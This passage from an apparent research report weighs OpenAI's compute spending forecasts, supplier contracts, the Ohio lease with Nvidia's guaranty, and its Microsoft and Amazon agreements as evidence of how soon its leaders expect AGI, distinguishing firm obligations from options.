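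Some evidence also suggests a real cut. OpenAI was trying to raise more than $100 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, and the $1.4 trillion figure had worried investors. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, may have adopted the new figure in response. Nvidia was also close to finalizing a $30 billion investment, far below the $100 billion it had once planned. The smaller investment is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted fewer chips, though, because Nvidia had tied the larger sum to gigawatts that OpenAI had yet to deploy.

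The February total looks mostly like a narrower count, presented in a way that would reassure investors. OpenAI may also have trimmed its plans, but comparing the two totals can't show by how much, because they count different things.

### The increases in July

By July, OpenAI had raised its forecast for compute spending through 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, attributes the 25% increase to OpenAI trying to give its models an edge while companies compete for computing power. 史 attributes it to new cloud contracts and to OpenAI's efforts to develop its own data centers after the Stargate venture struggled.

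The largest known addition was to the Amazon contract. At the end of February, about a week after the $600 billion target came out, OpenAI expanded that contract from $38 billion to $138 billion, with the extra $100 billion spread over eight years. If OpenAI spends the extra money evenly from 2026, it will spend about $63 billion of it through 2030. That would explain less than half of the increase, and even less if the $600 billion target already allowed for the Amazon deal.

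OpenAI also announced a data center in Georgia in July, with 3.2 gigawatts of power due between 2028 and 2032. 史 puts its cost at $20 billion, while now財經's *AI丨OpenAI算力開支目標飆升至7500億美元* (2026) puts it at more than $30 billion. These estimates work out to only about $6–9 billion per gigawatt. Since the computer hardware alone costs about $30 billion per gigawatt, both estimates must leave out most or all of the chips.

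A still higher total appeared in September, after the Financial Times obtained a presentation that OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal. The presentation put spending for 2026–2030 at about $856 billion, 43% above the February target. Stan (2026), who compares the two sets of figures in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the $856 billion is for compute and infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a broader definition.

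The dates support that caution. The $750 billion forecast and the $856 billion presentation both date from July and run to 2030. OpenAI's plans could have grown by $106 billion within the month, but the presentation more likely included items that the compute forecast left out. If so, the increase in compute alone is closer to 25% than to 43%.

The July presentation also closely matches Altman's original total. Its average of $171 billion a year is almost the same as the $175 billion implied by $1.4 trillion over eight years. Spending $856 billion by the end of 2030 would leave $544 billion for the next three years, or about $181 billion a year. Either OpenAI had restored most of February's cut by July, or the cut was never large.

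This makes the revisions poor evidence about AGI. If the February figure meant that OpenAI's leaders had pushed back their AGI timelines, the next revision would mean that they had brought them forward again within five months. Changes in the period covered and the definition used, along with new contracts, explain both revisions more simply.

### Bernstein's estimate from the disclosed deals

In November 2026, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler estimated OpenAI's spending from its disclosed agreements instead of its forecasts. He found that the agreements would lead to an estimated $614 billion of spending by 2030, and that spending would peak at $184 billion in 2031, according to 杨 (2026), *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. He assumed that every contract he had identified would run to plan. Construction delays, canceled projects or changes to hardware orders would reduce or delay the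 spending.

His estimate is $136 billion below OpenAI's $750 billion forecast and $242 billion below the figure in the July presentation. That gap could include contracts OpenAI has signed but not disclosed and spending on its own data centers. The rest would be computing that OpenAI expects to buy but has not yet ordered.

Yang lists the Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave contracts, which total about $710 billion. Moerdler's figures for the years through 2031 already add up to $798 billion, so he must have included other agreements or put his own prices on deals that have none. He also had to guess some of the timing, because OpenAI has not published a schedule for the $250 billion it promised Microsoft. Moving $50 billion of that from 2030 to 2032 would lower his total for 2030 to $564 billion without changing any contract.

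Annual payments under the disclosed deals would peak at $184 billion in 2031. At the Oracle contract's average rent of about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, that would rent roughly 14 gigawatts, a little under half of the 30 gigawatts Altman announced.

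## Separating firm obligations from options in the contracts

Bernstein's estimate assumes that every contract runs to plan. If OpenAI's leaders changed their minds, how much the company would owe would depend on the contracts' terms. A firm obligation is a payment that OpenAI must make under a signed contract once the supplier has delivered. An option is a right to take more capacity later, or to delay or leave, without owing the full price.

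Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. Have the companies signed a contract, or only a letter of intent or term sheet, which outlines a deal they still hope to make?
2. When does OpenAI start paying, and do the payments rise?
3. What does the supplier have to deliver before a payment is due?
4. Can OpenAI cancel, delay or take less, and at what price?
5. Who loses money if OpenAI doesn't pay?

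Securities filings are the best source because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in them. Press releases tend to give the maximum figure. For OpenAI, most answers come from its suppliers' filings, and the fourth question often has no public answer. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contract value.

Anthropic's filings show what such terms can look like. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the computing. Anthropic can still end those three deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. OpenAI's cloud contracts may have similar terms, though that is a guess.

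The best single figure for OpenAI's commitments comes from its own accounts, which The Information reviewed. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports around $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for compute, which is a little under half of Altman's $1.4 trillion. OpenAI's balance sheet on March 31, 2026 showed no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, because future payments for computing not yet delivered mostly stay off it.

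The Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon contracts total $688 billion before subtracting anything OpenAI had already paid. They could account for nearly all of the $665 billion, leaving little for 26 gigawatts of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. OpenAI's accountants therefore seem to treat most of the chip deals as plans rather than firm obligations.

### The chip deals

OpenAI and Nvidia signed only a letter of intent in September 2025, and OpenAI expected to settle the details "in the coming weeks". In December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the deal was still a letter of intent (Roytburg, 2025). Two months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the proposed $100 billion investment was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider each funding round separately (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, Nvidia was finalizing a smaller $30 billion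 investment.

A letter of intent normally obliges neither side to complete the deal, but people can easily mistake one for a firm commitment. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, wrote in a letter to OpenAI that the company had "agreed to purchase at least 10 gigawatts of computing power" from Nvidia.

The AMD deal is partly firm. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt of chips. AMD disclosed no such commitment for the other five gigawatts. It didn't file the purchase agreement, which could set a minimum purchase for later years, but AMD would have had an obvious reason to announce one.

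AMD's warrant encourages OpenAI to buy the rest. It lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total. The first batch vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt. The last batch vests only if OpenAI's purchases reach six gigawatts and AMD's share price reaches $600. Other technical and commercial conditions apply, and AMD redacted the detailed schedule.

The full warrant would be worth $96 billion at $600 a share. Epoch AI estimates that hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt, so six gigawatts of chips would cost $180 billion, and OpenAI could get back more than half of that in shares. The two companies agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for tax purposes.

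The warrant expires on October 5, 2030, and OpenAI loses any shares that have not vested by then. This gives OpenAI a financial reason to take all six gigawatts by late 2030, whatever its leaders think about AGI. If OpenAI hurries to install AMD chips in 2029 to meet this deadline, observers could easily misread the rush as reflecting a belief about AI timelines.

OpenAI can also meet its AMD commitment through approved third parties. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November 2026 to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years. If TensorWave is an approved buyer, that contract could cover nearly half of the binding gigawatt. TensorWave would pay for the chips up front, and OpenAI would rent them.

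The Broadcom deal is harder to classify because the companies announced 10 gigawatts on the basis of a term sheet and gave no price or minimum order. Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeno, in its 2027 fiscal year, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. Broadcom also warned that land, power and buildings would determine when the capacity arrives. The investor Tomasz Tunguz values the whole deal at $350 billion, but he got this figure by multiplying 10 gigawatts by an industry benchmark of $35 billion per gigawatt.

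Estimates like this can end up in totals of what OpenAI "owes". PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, counts more than $1.15 trillion of obligations, including the Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom deals, and argues that they "do not flex downward" if revenue falls short. Tunguz's total is also $1.15 trillion. PitchBook's description fits AMD's first gigawatt and probably most of the cloud contracts, but not a letter of intent or five gigawatts of AMD chips that OpenAI has made no known promise to buy. Of the 26 gigawatts in the three deals, the companies disclosed only AMD's first gigawatt as a binding purchase.

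OpenAI's smaller contract with Cerebras separates the firm order from the option more clearly. According to Claw Times, citing CNBC's report on a Cerebras filing, OpenAI can buy another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030 and holds warrants that vest fully only if it buys 2 gigawatts. The difference implies a firm order of about 0.75 gigawatts. Cerebras expected to earn 15% of its $24.6 billion in contracted future revenue during 2026 and 2027, leaving about $21 billion for later years.

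### The cloud contracts

Payments under OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle begin in 2027. PitchBook puts them at $60 billion a year from the start, but Oracle first disclosed a lower figure, just over $30 billion a year, which suggests that the payments rise over time. 杨 reports that Bernstein's Moerdler also expects costs to build up as suppliers open capacity in batches.

Suppose OpenAI pays $30 billion in 2027 and the payments then rise by the same amount each year. To reach $300 billion in five years, they would have to be:

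$30 billion + $45 billion + $60 billion + $75 billion + $90 billion = $300 billion

OpenAI would then have paid $75 billion by the end of 2028, compared with $120 billion if the payments were spread evenly. The real schedule is not public, and late construction would delay the payments further.

Oracle has to spend heavily before it collects this money. 鲍 and 张 report that it expected about $70 billion of net capital spending in its 2027 fiscal year and planned to raise around $40 billion from lenders and shareholders. In November 2026 Oracle said its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

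Oracle's accounts also suggest that the contract is mostly firm. Its contracted future revenue, which stood at $638 billion, had risen by $317 billion in the quarter when the OpenAI deal became public. US accounting rules allow only enforceable contracts in this figure. OpenAI may still have a right to leave if Oracle delivers late, as Anthropic does with some of its Microsoft capacity.

Microsoft's $250 billion contract has no published schedule, so Tunguz assumes six years, or about $42 billion a year. If the contract lets OpenAI defer most of the spending until after 2030, OpenAI could buy relatively little Azure capacity in the next few years without breaking its promise. Microsoft also owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to Warren. That gives it a reason to renegotiate unpaid bills rather than push OpenAI into bankruptcy and lose money as a shareholder.

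The enlarged $138 billion Amazon contract has a clearer timetable. It averages about $17 billion a year over eight years and includes 2 gigawatts of capacity using Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Because some of Amazon's servers were available immediately, this contract began to cost money earlier than most of the others. Its exit terms are not public.

The $22.4 billion figure for OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave is a ceiling. 杨 reports Bernstein's warning that it isn't guaranteed revenue. OpenAI may have promised to pay some smaller minimum, but we can't work out that amount from the ceiling alone.

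### The Ohio lease and Nvidia's backstop

Under its 20-year lease on about 8 IT gigawatts in Ohio, OpenAI pays its landlord, SB Energy, only for completed capacity. The project still depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing, according to OpenAI, so the company may never owe rent on the full 8 gigawatts.

The obligation becomes much firmer after a building opens. Nvidia's quarterly report for July (Nvidia, 2026) describes nine construction phases for the first 4.25 gigawatts, each with its own 20-year lease term. If the rest of the campus follows the same pattern, a phase that opens in 2032 would commit OpenAI to paying rent until 2052.

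Nvidia also filed a template of its guaranty to SB Energy, with many terms redacted. In it, the tenant's parent company guarantees everything the tenant owes. Nvidia identifies its customer as an affiliate of OpenAI, so the parent is presumably OpenAI, which would still owe the rent if its subsidiary had no money and defaulted. According to the template, the landlord agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia provided its guaranty, so OpenAI's own promise was not enough.

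The backstop would work in these steps:

1. SB Energy completes a phase and gets it ready for service. Nvidia owes nothing for a loss on the phase before then. (The template also defines a separate payment for leases that end earlier, but Nvidia redacted how it is calculated.)
2. The tenant becomes insolvent, or it misses payments and doesn't catch up in the time allowed. For missed payments, SB Energy must also have the right to end the lease and intend to use it.
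3. Nvidia checks that one of these events has happened. It can then take over the lease, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, have it sell the site, or let the lease end. It can also put off the choice for up to a year while paying certain costs.
4. If SB Energy recovers less than a guaranteed minimum value from a new tenant or a sale, Nvidia pays the difference, up to its cap.

The cap for all nine phases is $105 billion, an average of about $11.7 billion per phase. If one phase had a guaranteed value of $12 billion and SB Energy sold it for $7 billion after OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia would owe SB Energy the $5 billion difference. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for such payments, according to StorageReview, but an insolvent OpenAI would probably repay little.

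Nvidia's exposure grows as SB Energy completes each phase and shrinks over that phase's 20-year term. Because the phases open at different times, the exposure may never reach the full $105 billion. The guaranty ends early if OpenAI gets a high enough credit rating, provides a bank guarantee or similar security, or terminates the lease as its terms allow. It also ends if a replacement tenant has a high enough rating, or once someone has paid the covered loss. Nvidia redacted three other events that would end the guaranty.

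The reference to termination by the tenant suggests that OpenAI can end the lease in some circumstances. This right may be narrow, such as a right to leave after a very long delay. Deutscher, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Nvidia would cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI "scraps the lease" and no other tenant appears. The template gives SB Energy less protection, because Nvidia pays after insolvency or missed payments but is released by a permitted termination. If OpenAI used a right to terminate, SB Energy would have to bear any remaining loss or rely on a termination fee in the lease.

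The State of AI points out that the backstop depends on finding another tenant when that might be hardest. If OpenAI can't pay its rent, other AI companies may also want less computing, so Nvidia's expected loss is larger than it would be if OpenAI's failure and the demand for data centers were independent.

Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, according to Fortune (2026). *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) explains that the later plan covered only about half the campus. If the guarantee had shrunk in proportion to the capacity covered, from 8 to 4.25 gigawatts, it would have been about $133 billion. Covering less of the campus would then account for $117 billion of the $145 billion cut, and covering less per gigawatt for the other $28 billion.

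Nvidia has an option, but no obligation, to support the remaining 3.75 gigawatts. SB Energy required a guaranty for the first half, so it may well want one for the second. The 8 gigawatts OpenAI announced could therefore depend partly on a decision Nvidia hasn't made.

The backstop covers parts of the rent and power payments but not the chips. Nvidia expects each generation of hardware at the site to involve about 1.5 million of its processors, according to Webull. In return for the backstop, Nvidia gets a site that will use its technology almost exclusively for 20 years. But neither Nvidia nor OpenAI has disclosed a promise to buy every new generation, so OpenAI may be able to upgrade more slowly if demand is weaker than expected.

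### The terms compared

| Deal | What is firm | When OpenAI pays | Known limits or exits | Who bears the loss if OpenAI doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, about $300 billion | Signed contract | From 2027, probably rising | Not public | Oracle and its lenders |
| Microsoft, $250 billion | Signed contract | No public schedule | Not public | Microsoft |
| Amazon, $138 billion | Signed contract | Over eight years | Not public | Amazon |
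| CoreWeave, up to $22.4 billion | Signed contracts, minimum not public | As CoreWeave supplies capacity | The total is a ceiling | CoreWeave and its lenders |
| Nvidia, 10 GW | Nothing in the letter of intent | No schedule | Neither side had to complete the deal | No one, unless the companies sign orders |
| AMD, 6 GW | First gigawatt | Not public | No known duty to buy the other 5 GW | AMD or a third-party buyer |
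| Broadcom, 10 GW | No public minimum | In stages, terms not public | Term sheet when announced | Not public |
| Cerebras, up to 2 GW | About 0.75 GW | Mostly after 2027 | Option on 1.25 GW | Cerebras |
| Ohio lease, about 8 IT GW | Signed 20-year lease | As phases open, from 2028 | Depends on construction; exit terms not public | SB Energy, with Nvidia covering up to $105 billion |

### How exits and late payments weaken the evidence

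A contract is stronger evidence of what its signers believe when being wrong would cost them more. Suppose a company is deciding whether to reserve computing for 2030. If it turns out to need the capacity, it gains G. If it doesn't, it loses L. A company that cares only about the average result should sign when its probability of needing the capacity, q, satisfies:

q × G > (1 − q) × L, which means q > L ÷ (G + L)

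In an invented example, a company gains $30 billion from a contract if it needs the computing capacity. If the contract is firm and the company would lose $60 billion by not needing the capacity, it should sign only if it thinks the chance of needing it is above 67%. If it can pay $5 billion to leave, it should sign if it thinks the chance is above 14%. Signing the firm contract therefore shows that the company's leaders thought they would probably need the capacity, while signing the option shows only that they thought they might.

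An option brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, because leaders who expected AGI by 2030 would take it, but so would leaders who expected fast growth, and even some who doubted that the growth would last. The five AMD gigawatts beyond the first are probably options, and the Nvidia letter of intent cost even less to abandon. Both deals added far more to the announced gigawatts than to what OpenAI had to pay.

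Back-loading the payments makes a firm promise cheaper too. At a discount rate of 10% a year, paying $10 billion in 2032 is equivalent to paying about $5.6 billion in 2026. OpenAI's leaders will also know much more about demand before most of the bills arrive. They will still be bound by any firm contract, but they will have time to find another user for the capacity or to negotiate with a supplier.

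The suppliers and their lenders may bear much of the remaining loss. PitchBook puts OpenAI's revenue at roughly $2 billion a month in early 2026, so $665 billion was almost 28 years of revenue at that rate. OpenAI can keep its promises only if it grows very quickly or raises a lot more money. If it does neither, its shareholders can lose their whole investment, but they don't have to pay the unpaid rent, so they would accept a riskier plan than if they had to cover the whole bill.

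Moerdler thinks the large cloud companies face little contract risk in the near term, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He is more worried about specialized computing companies, which rely on expensive financing and would suffer if the capacity shortage eased.

### What it would still cost OpenAI to leave

Options also cost money, so a company wouldn't keep acquiring them indefinitely if it saw no use for the capacity. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI and SoftBank invested $1 billion in SB Energy months before the Ohio deal. Nvidia's guaranty template also mentions a security deposit, which SB Energy could draw on after a default, but its size is not public. Such payments work like reservation fees, although OpenAI might recover its investment in SB Energy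 by selling the shares.

Equity is another possible cost. When OpenAI sells shares to a supplier such as Nvidia, its existing owners keep a smaller part of the company. But OpenAI gets cash in return, so the owners lose out only if the shares are worth more than the buyer paid. A leader confident that AGI would soon make OpenAI far more valuable would therefore be reluctant to sell, unless the company needed the money to reach AGI.

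AMD and Cerebras instead give OpenAI rights to their own shares, which makes buying chips cheaper and stopping more expensive. If OpenAI bought only the first gigawatt from AMD, it would forfeit most or all of the later batches of shares, which could be worth tens of billions of dollars. That is a strong reason to continue, but AMD created it, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed before they signed.

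Breaking a commitment could also damage OpenAI's relations with its suppliers. OpenAI has told investors that Microsoft provides "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to Newsfilter, so a dispute with Microsoft over one contract could threaten both OpenAI's funding and its compute. The shortage adds to this risk because suppliers can favor reliable customers. Huang said that Nvidia's supply chain could meet only about 70% of demand, as 鲍 and 张 report. But while the shortage lasts, a supplier can also resell capacity that OpenAI gives up, so it may release OpenAI from a contract for a modest fee.

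These costs make it unlikely that the contracts are only for show. They would deter a company that expected demand to stall, but would be much less of a deterrent to one that expected several more years of rapid growth, because it would plan to use the capacity and keep its suppliers anyway. A large premium for early delivery would better distinguish a company expecting AGI by 2030 from one expecting only rapid growth, but the published terms include no such premium.

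## What the Microsoft agreement says about AGI and 2032

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft is more direct evidence of beliefs about AGI than its data center contracts are. For several years, the arrival of AGI would have changed which OpenAI technology Microsoft could use and what OpenAI had to pay. They have since removed most of these conditions, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models now runs through 2032, even if AGI arrives sooner.

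### OpenAI's right to withhold AGI

When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would pay for computing by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from that statement onward. OpenAI later said on its website that its board would determine when it had reached AGI. Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms would not cover such a system, according to the passage Fortune (2024) quotes. By deciding that a system was AGI, OpenAI's board could therefore deny Microsoft the rights to what might be OpenAI's most valuable product.

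The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is hard to apply in a contract. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test, according to The Information, which Willison quotes. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

The profit test could give a very different date from the charter's definition. OpenAI might earn $100 billion over many years from ordinary chatbots. A system that outperformed people at most work, as the charter requires, might earn much less if competitors had similar systems and cut their prices. The test required only the ability to generate the profits, so someone would have had to forecast them.

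By 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft were in conflict over the clause. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI executives, including Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was skeptical, and his company was trying to remove the clause. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

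The threat of declaring AGI gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft, so OpenAI's executives had a reason to seem close to AGI whatever they privately thought. Their reported belief is therefore weaker evidence of a short timeline than it looks.

### The October 2025 terms

The companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 (Microsoft (2025)) and the definitive agreement on October 28. They published a summary of its terms, including several that depended on AGI:

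- **Declaration.** OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it.
- **Models and products.** Microsoft's rights would last through 2032 and would include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- **Research.** Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential development methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.
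- **Exclusivity.** Microsoft would keep its exclusive license, and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, until AGI. The API is the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.
- **Revenue share.** OpenAI would keep giving Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period.

The research limit would not affect Microsoft's rights to a model's architecture or weights (the numbers it learns in training), because OpenAI and Microsoft did not count these as research. But research did include models meant only for internal use. If OpenAI built an AGI and used it only to speed up its own research, Microsoft could lose access to that system while keeping its rights to everything OpenAI released.

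The companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how the contract defined AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, Altman and Nadella had no shared definition or timeline when they discussed the agreement on a podcast. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August, according to another Decoder article. The panel could settle a dispute about whether AGI had arrived, but its existence is not evidence of when the companies expected to need it.

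The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology for this before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds "significantly larger" than the systems used to train leading models at the time. This suggests that the negotiators associated AGI with much larger training runs than those of 2025. They did not publish the thresholds or say when anyone might reach them.

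### The April 2026 amendment

On February 27, 2026, the companies said that the license was still exclusive and that the contract's definition of AGI and process for verifying it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They amended the agreement on April 27.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| License to models and products | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive license | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
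| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Not in the published summary | Ended |
| Research methods | Until verified AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Expert panel | Verifies OpenAI's declaration | Not mentioned |

Microsoft (2026) says OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stays the same, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives it as 20%. The companies did not publish the cap on the payments.

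Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, also reads the new wording as ending the "until AGI" condition. They are right that the payments no longer depend on AGI, and the exclusive license has already ended, so AGI can no longer end it. But the companies did not say they had changed the limit on Microsoft's access to research methods. If the October term still applies, a verified AGI before the end of 2030 would end that access.

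A dispute over cloud sales was a more immediate cause of the amendment than AGI, and the companies dealt with the AGI condition while settling it. Amazon had agreed in February to invest in OpenAI and to offer OpenAI's models to cloud customers, and Microsoft considered legal action over that deal, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026). The day after Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, Amazon announced that it would sell OpenAI's models, as Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) reports.

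Even so, the new end date for the payments is a small test of what OpenAI expects. Suppose OpenAI pays $10 billion a year in revenue share (an invented figure), and that under the October terms only verified AGI would have ended the payments.

- If the panel would have verified AGI at the end of 2028, the April terms make OpenAI pay for two more years, at a cost of $20 billion.
- If the panel would have verified AGI at the end of 2034, the April terms let OpenAI stop four years earlier and save $40 billion.

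If those were the only two possible dates, the change would save OpenAI money on average unless the chance of the 2028 date was above two-thirds. The cap makes the change even more attractive. OpenAI's acceptance of the change is therefore weak evidence that its leaders were not almost certain of a verified AGI by 2028. The evidence is weak because OpenAI also gained the right to sell through any cloud provider, which might have justified the extra payments even if its leaders were certain.

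Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. OpenAI has forecast more than $280 billion of revenue for 2030. A 20% share of all of that revenue would be more than $56 billion, so the undisclosed cap may matter more to OpenAI than the end date.

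### What rights after AGI are worth

The October agreement gave Microsoft something it had lacked, the right to use models that OpenAI made after reaching AGI. The value of that right depends on *p*, the probability that AGI arrives before the end of 2032:

value to Microsoft = *p* × what Microsoft would gain from using those models

cost to OpenAI = *p* × what OpenAI would lose by sharing them

Suppose, using invented figures, that Microsoft would gain $200 billion and OpenAI would lose $150 billion. The loss could instead exceed the gain if competition between the two companies drove down prices.

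| Chance of AGI before the end of 2032 | Value to Microsoft | Cost to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 20% | $40 billion | $30 billion |
| 50% | $100 billion | $75 billion |

Even at a 5% chance, the right is worth $10 billion to Microsoft. Companies will negotiate hard over that much, so the negotiation shows only that Microsoft and OpenAI did not treat the chance as negligible.

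The two sides can also disagree about the probability. If Microsoft put it at 10%, it would offer at most $20 billion for the right. If OpenAI's leaders put it at 50%, they would want at least $75 billion, and the companies could not agree on this term by itself. If OpenAI's leaders also put it at 10%, they would accept anything above $15 billion, and the companies could easily agree on a price between $15 billion and $20 billion. So giving up the right to withhold AGI was harder to justify for leaders who were confident that AGI was near.

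OpenAI's concession would be evidence against short timelines if it stood alone, but it came in the same package as the restructuring, the end of Microsoft's right of first refusal and the $250 billion Azure purchase. A leader who expected AGI by 2030 might still have accepted the package because OpenAI needed the restructuring to raise money. Outsiders can't infer a probability from one term without knowing what the others were worth.

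The value of the license also depends on the year AGI arrives. Microsoft would have five years of access before the license ended if AGI arrived at the start of 2028, but only one if it arrived at the start of 2032. At $40 billion a year, that access would be worth $200 billion in the first case and $40 billion in the second. Microsoft and OpenAI could therefore agree on the chance of AGI by 2032 and still value the license very differently.

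### Why the companies might have chosen 2032

The 2032 date may mean that both companies thought AGI before then was likely enough to bargain over. This is plausible, since the agreement explicitly mentions models made after AGI and the companies had reportedly argued for months about the clause. But a probability of only a few percent could have been enough to bargain over.

Microsoft also had a reason to bargain even if it thought real AGI was decades away, because OpenAI might declare AGI and withhold its technology. Suppose Microsoft saw a 20% chance of a premature declaration that would cost it $50 billion of access to ordinary models. Protection against that would be worth $10 billion, the same as in the 5% row of the table, even if Microsoft didn't believe in AGI.

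Another reading is that the companies wanted the date of AGI to matter less. An AI company raising hundreds of billions of dollars can more easily explain to investors a license that ends in 2032 than one that ends when a panel recognizes AGI, which nobody has publicly defined. Microsoft's inclusion of "greater predictability" among the benefits of the April revision supports this reading. Both revisions also replaced an AGI limit with a calendar date, in October for model rights and in April for the revenue share.

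The two readings can both be true, since a company has no reason to protect itself against an event it considers impossible. But the wish for certainty explains more of the changes, and leaders would want certainty almost regardless of when they expected AGI.

Neither reading makes 2032 a forecast. The companies described the date as an extension of Microsoft's existing rights, so it replaced an earlier end date. If both sides had been sure of AGI in 2028, Microsoft would have wanted a license lasting well beyond 2032, and OpenAI would have wanted one ending before 2028. They could have compromised on 2032, but they could also have reached that date through an ordinary negotiation over how long Microsoft would keep selling OpenAI's models.

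### The milestone in Amazon's investment

Amazon's deal with OpenAI may also have tied money to AGI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (February 2026) relayed a report by The Information that Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock listing. The companies were still negotiating the terms.

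The signed contract confirms that a stock listing would trigger Amazon's investment, but not that AGI would. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon had to invest the $35 billion when OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. The obligation would end if Amazon had not invested the money by December 31, 2028. The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), calls the milestone a "Mandatory Funding Event", but Amazon redacted the definition.

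Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon contract has no AGI clause like Microsoft's. But his remark doesn't rule out an AGI milestone, because reaching it would have triggered a payment rather than ended the deal.

Even if the milestone was AGI, the contract would be a poor guide to how likely the companies thought AGI was, because a stock listing alone was enough to make Amazon pay. If the chance of a listing by the end of 2028 was 90%, and the chance of AGI was an independent 5%, including AGI as an alternative trigger would raise the chance of payment only from 90% to 90.5%. OpenAI announced that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months" when certain conditions were met, which fits a listing or some modest technical goal better than AGI.

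Amazon could also buy the shares whenever it liked, at a fixed price of roughly $688 each, or $35 billion for about 50.9 million shares. If OpenAI built an AGI and its value soared, Amazon would want to buy at that price even if it didn't have to. An AGI condition would therefore protect OpenAI mainly if OpenAI met the milestone and Amazon still didn't think the shares were worth the price.

Amazon had paid the full $35 billion by the end of July 2026. *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after that, and that it didn't say which milestones, if any, had released the money. OpenAI had not listed its shares. 金融界, citing the Financial Times, describes the other milestone as a major AI breakthrough and reports that OpenAI had not reached that either. People familiar with the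 deal told the newspaper that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft.

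## Checking what has been built and when the rest is due

OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had secured more than 10 gigawatts of US capacity, a goal it had set for 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explains that this figure refers to signed contracts. Abilene, with about 0.3 gigawatts, was the only Stargate site with computers running. To estimate how much capacity OpenAI can use in a given year, it is better to start from its past totals and then check each site against satellite images, permits and suppliers' statements.

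### OpenAI's total so far

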